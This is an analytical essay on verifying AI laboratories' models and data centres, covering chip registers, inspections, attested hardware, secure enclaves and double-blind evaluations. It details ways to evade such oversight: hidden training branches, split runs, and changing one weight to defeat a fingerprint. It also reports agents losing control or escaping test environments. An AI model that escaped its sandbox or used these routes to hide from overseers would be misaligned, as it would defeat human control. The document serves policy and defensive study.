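California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, officials with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Even so, they say they did not get what they asked for. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*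 (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. It also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support this objection, but they are no reason for a state investigator to have to sue for a full list.

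## Technical proposals for verifying AI models and data centres

California's investigators complained that OpenAI answered their subpoenas mostly with material it had already published. Researchers have proposed checks that use evidence from chips, buildings, electricity meters and staff, and so depend less on what a laboratory chooses to hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey most of these ideas at length. Both deal with rival governments that would spend heavily on cheating. A regulator checking one company would be looking for the same kind of file, but would face a weaker opponent.

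### What shows from outside

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 130 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the construction, infrared cameras can pick out a building that stays at a steady temperature day and night, and the grid operator knows where the power goes. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so large purchases also leave records. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find secret data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips.

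Keeping the address of such a site secret therefore offers little protection. Outsiders can't see which of its thousands of servers hold a model with its safeguards off, or whether any do, and a thief needs that information far more than the address. An overseer could publish a list of large AI sites at little risk while keeping confidential which models each one holds.

Smaller sites are much easier to conceal. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already has about 500 data centres that can draw more than 10 megawatts. A developer could also split a 100,000-chip training run between 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical, at a cost that a determined government would accept.

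Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computing every year. The survey cites a roughly threefold reduction a year, so a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Satellites and power meters will probably still detect the biggest projects, but they will miss more and more of the projects that train models as capable as the leading ones of a few years earlier.

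### A terabyte on one drive

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte and fit on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. A computer that reads two gigabytes a second could copy it in a little over eight minutes.

A 10 kg limit on nerve agent works because quantity is a fair measure of danger and any diverted agent is missing from the store. A limit of three copies of a model would have neither advantage, because one copy can do nearly all the harm that three can, and making a fourth leaves the original three in place.

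Using the copy does require chips, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each could hold the one-terabyte model. They would draw about 19 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes. A leading model can therefore be run secretly in a single room, although satellites might notice the site needed to train it.

Most of the technical proposals are designed for large AI projects. Baker and colleagues limit their survey to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A laboratory could keep a helpful-only model for years and test it every week without coming near that scale.

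### Seven ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a developer's declared uses of AI chips are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Nuclear inspectors likewise check declarations for correctness and completeness. The table lists seven mechanisms, with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each would take to design and put in place.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it exposes | Time needed |
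|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the declared chips and where they are | Size and location of sites | Under 1 year |
| Site inspection | The declared chips are there and nobody has altered them | Layout and equipment | Under 1 year, or up to 2 with constant monitoring |
| Design checks during construction | The building has no hidden rooms | Floor plans | No estimate |
| Attested hardware | Which program ran on a chip | Very little, if the chip is secure | 1–4 years |
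| Re-running samples | The declared training produced the declared model | Weights, data and code, to the checking computers | 1–5 years |
| Secured room | Agreed facts about a declared model | Only the agreed answers | 1–6 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Whatever staff say beyond the agreed questions | Under 1 year |

The estimates date from November 2024 and assume governments care as much as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. Two years later, no government has ordered a programme on that scale, so the shorter periods have not necessarily run out.

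### Counting chips and inspecting buildings

Under a chip register, owners would report every AI chip they hold and where it is, and update the entry when they sell one. The hardest step would be starting the register, because millions of chips were already in use in 2024 and nobody was tracking them centrally. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing AI agreements through hardware, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves ordinary graphics cards for later research.

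An overseer could check roughly where an AI chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 km from the sender. This would confirm that the chip is still in the right region without revealing its address, which suits holders who worry about leaks. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

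Inspectors could do much of the same work with less technology. They would visit a declared site and compare a random sample of chip serial numbers with the register. They would also install cameras and monitor the exits to prevent anyone from removing chips between visits. American and Russian inspectors monitored missile factories in a similar way under the START treaty. Inspectors could also compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw, although a mixture of old and new chips would make this unreliable.

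A design check takes place before a data centre is finished, so it comes too late for existing buildings. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that the plans don't leave out a room or a pipe, and data centre inspectors could look for space that might house undeclared servers. Baker and colleagues include design checks among the measures that are too limited or too easy to evade to rely on alone.

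All three methods track supplies rather than the dangerous model itself, much as UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme through its imports of growth medium, which it needed by the tonne. But these methods could miss a model stored on a drive, because it needs no chips until someone runs it.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attested hardware is a chip that lets an outsider verify what software it is running. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of software, which is a short code that changes if the software does. It signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into it. An overseer who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of an approved program. Some chips can also encrypt their memory while they work, which creates a sealed area called a secure enclave.

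A chip's built-in security features could in principle give the clearest view of what the chip does while revealing the least about the holder's secrets, but the chips may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

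Separate devices could monitor the chips from outside, some by recording the data passing between servers and others by measuring power or heat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, even when the two sides have no processor they both trust. This would provide raw evidence of what the computers did, but the paper does not address undeclared computers.

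A more ambitious design puts a secure processor and an AI chip in one case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, which may explain why much of the field still consists of proposals.

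### Repeating part of the work

An overseer can check how a laboratory trained a model by repeating a small part of the training. The laboratory saves the model's weights at regular intervals and keeps the data and settings. If it has 1,000 snapshots, the overseer might pick number 412 at random, repeat the declared training up to the next snapshot, and check whether the result is close to number 413. As with visits to declared sites, a few random samples will probably miss a single falsely declared step.

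A dishonest developer might fake snapshots that pass the test without doing the training, or present one large run as several small ones. Researchers have suggested countermeasures, such as making every run start from random numbers that the overseer can reproduce, but they don't know whether these would stop a determined cheat.

A true record of the declared training can also leave out a branch. Brackwell, the invented laboratory with three declared copies of a safeguards-off model, could truthfully document how it trained its public model. If it then secretly trained one of the snapshots a little further to comply with every request, the overseer's samples would all still match the record.

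To detect the branch, the overseer would have to account for the computing time left over. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Running a one-terabyte model on 16 chips for the whole month takes 11,520 chip-hours, or 0.16 per cent of the total. The records would need to be accurate to about one part in 600 to reveal it, and even honest records are much less accurate than that. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they may do 50 per cent more work in a training run than the developer reports. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit only cases where a small undeclared fraction doesn't matter. Such measurements are therefore unsuitable for overseeing a dangerous model held for testing, which could run within that fraction.

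### The room and the people

Re-running a sample exposes the weights, data and code, so the two sides need a secure place to do it. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the overseer supplies and operates the computers, which means it doesn't have to trust the laboratory's machines. The laboratory controls the space around the computers. It can search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much information comes out, so it doesn't have to rely on the overseer's discretion.

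The reviewers who went to OpenAI in August worked under terms that let the company remove non-public information afterwards. If a review took place in a secured room, the parties would agree beforehand what information could leave it, perhaps only a single yes or no. A strict limit makes it harder to investigate unexpected findings, because each extra answer could reveal a secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors live on site with little contact with home. The parties could also use an AI inspector and wipe its memory afterwards, but both sides would first have to trust the AI.

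Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the overseer regularly. This would help in California, where staff who could correct the summaries may never see them.

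The same reasoning is weaker for a holding than for a training project. Building a model takes hundreds of people, but one person can copy it and a handful can run it. Laboratories also restrict access to their most dangerous models for good security reasons, which reduces the number of possible witnesses, and there may be fewer still as AI systems do more of the engineering. Staff are still probably the best available source for finding an undeclared copy, because every other method depends on knowing which building or computer to examine.

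### A fingerprint for Brackwell's model

Suppose Brackwell gives its regulator a hash of the safeguards-off weights, a 64-character code that identifies the file. A year later, an inspector visits the main site, where Brackwell has declared two copies, and has a computer calculate the hash of each. Both match the regulator's hash, so she knows that the two files are identical to the one Brackwell declared.

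She has to trust the computer that does the calculation, because a rigged machine could just display the expected code. If she brings her own, Brackwell will want to keep it afterwards, since it has read the weights. Warhead inspectors face a larger version of this problem with the sealed box.

Now suppose Brackwell's engineers have trained the model for another hour since making the declaration. A trillion weights may have moved by tiny amounts, and the model may behave almost exactly as before, but the hash is completely different. Changing a single weight, or storing each weight in a more compact form, would also produce a mismatch. The inspector can learn from a mismatch that the file has changed, but not whether the change was trivial or made the model much more dangerous.

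Brackwell would therefore have to declare a new fingerprint for every version it keeps and explain how each version was made from the previous one. The inspector could test the explanation by having part of the extra training re-run. If she instead searched the company's computers for files that matched the declared fingerprint, anyone could hide a copy from her by altering one of its weights.

The fingerprint does not help find an unaltered hidden copy, because it identifies a file's contents and is the same however many copies exist. Brackwell could have a fourth copy on a drive in another city, and the three declared files would still match.

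A hash of the weights alone can't distinguish between products that use the same weights with different filters, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models may. Scher and Thiergart propose using attested hardware to hash the weights together with the software that runs them, during the test and in everyday use. An overseer could then confirm that the laboratory is running the same combination it tested, at least on the computers she knows about.

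### Tests that neither side could read

The most advanced of these proposals in practice is a test that keeps the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer. A tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers. The developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score would mean little. The tester may also have security reasons for not sharing questions about weapons. The developer has equally good reasons for not handing over the model's weights.

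In 2024 Anthropic, the British AI institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tested a secure enclave with material that was already public. They loaded it with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and questions from a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides approved. The test itself took less than two hours and used a sample of five rows of data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025) described it as unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

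On 27 August 2026 Google announced a trial that used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content.

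Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the general procedure:

1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of that software and checks it.
3. Google sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
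5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The blacked-out code could send the questions to Google. The intended safeguard is software that checks this code and allows it to use only a list of harmless operations, none of which can send data out. In the Gemini test, the engineers could not apply this check to all of Google's code because rewriting it would have taken too long, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

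Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and supplied the service that checked the enclave's signature. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire against them, but here the cloud company was also the company under test. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. The trial would be more convincing if the enclave ran on another company's cloud and an independent party checked its signature.

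The work mainly took people's time, because lawyers had to negotiate agreements and each side had to review code. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it. Their report gives no test scores. The test was also limited in size, because the whole model ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips working together inside a protected group, which the team describes as its next step.

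They also speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the hash and stop the machine. That might help, since agents escaped from several such tests over the summer. But the chip hashes software as it loads, so an agent that exploited a flaw in a program already running might leave the hash unchanged.

The trial is good evidence that an institute can test a secret commercial model with secret questions. A government could use the method to ask about nerve agents without revealing to the company which questions matter. The government would still have to establish which model was in the enclave. In the trial, Google supplied the file, and the procedure would not have revealed a more dangerous version elsewhere. The American standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, has also announced a collaboration with OpenMined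 on private evaluations.

### Keeping weights in a few places

If stray copies of a dangerous model cannot be found reliably, the alternative is to prevent them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the model's weights in the data centre where the developer trained it, and perhaps a few others, and monitoring those sites closely. The overseer would check what leaves each site, and testers and customers would send in questions and receive answers without getting the weights. Smallpox virus is kept under a similar arrangement, in two authorised repositories that are inspected regularly.

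Oversight has to begin before the first copy of a model leaves the laboratory, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Security would also have to be strong enough to prevent theft by the laboratory's own staff, and an outside party would have to be able to verify it. Protecting a model from the most capable governments would require RAND's highest security level.

A laboratory can transfer some of a model's ability to another model without copying the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could train a powerful "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that it sells. The overseer would therefore need to know who has asked for a confined model's answers and what the laboratory does with them.

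The main objection to confinement is that it makes a single failure more damaging. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the US government brings the most advanced AI development into one project. She warns that such a project, if careless or badly secured, could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. A thief who broke in, a government that seized the building, or an official who already controlled it might get everything at once.

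The objection is strongest when several companies' models are kept in the same building. Keeping fewer copies of one model doesn't increase what a thief can take, because every copy is complete. If Brackwell cut its three copies to one at each site, it would lose little and have fewer files to guard. But if the regulator made Brackwell and four rivals keep their safeguards-off models in the same vault, one break-in could expose all five. An overseer could therefore limit the number of copies of each model without putting different companies' models together.

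Seizure is harder to guard against than theft, because whoever takes the only authorised site gains the model and denies it to everyone else, including the people using it for defence. An encrypted backup elsewhere would help, with the key divided so that no single company or official could decrypt the backup. Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, although these may be the best guarded, because foreign inspectors would find it much harder to get in.
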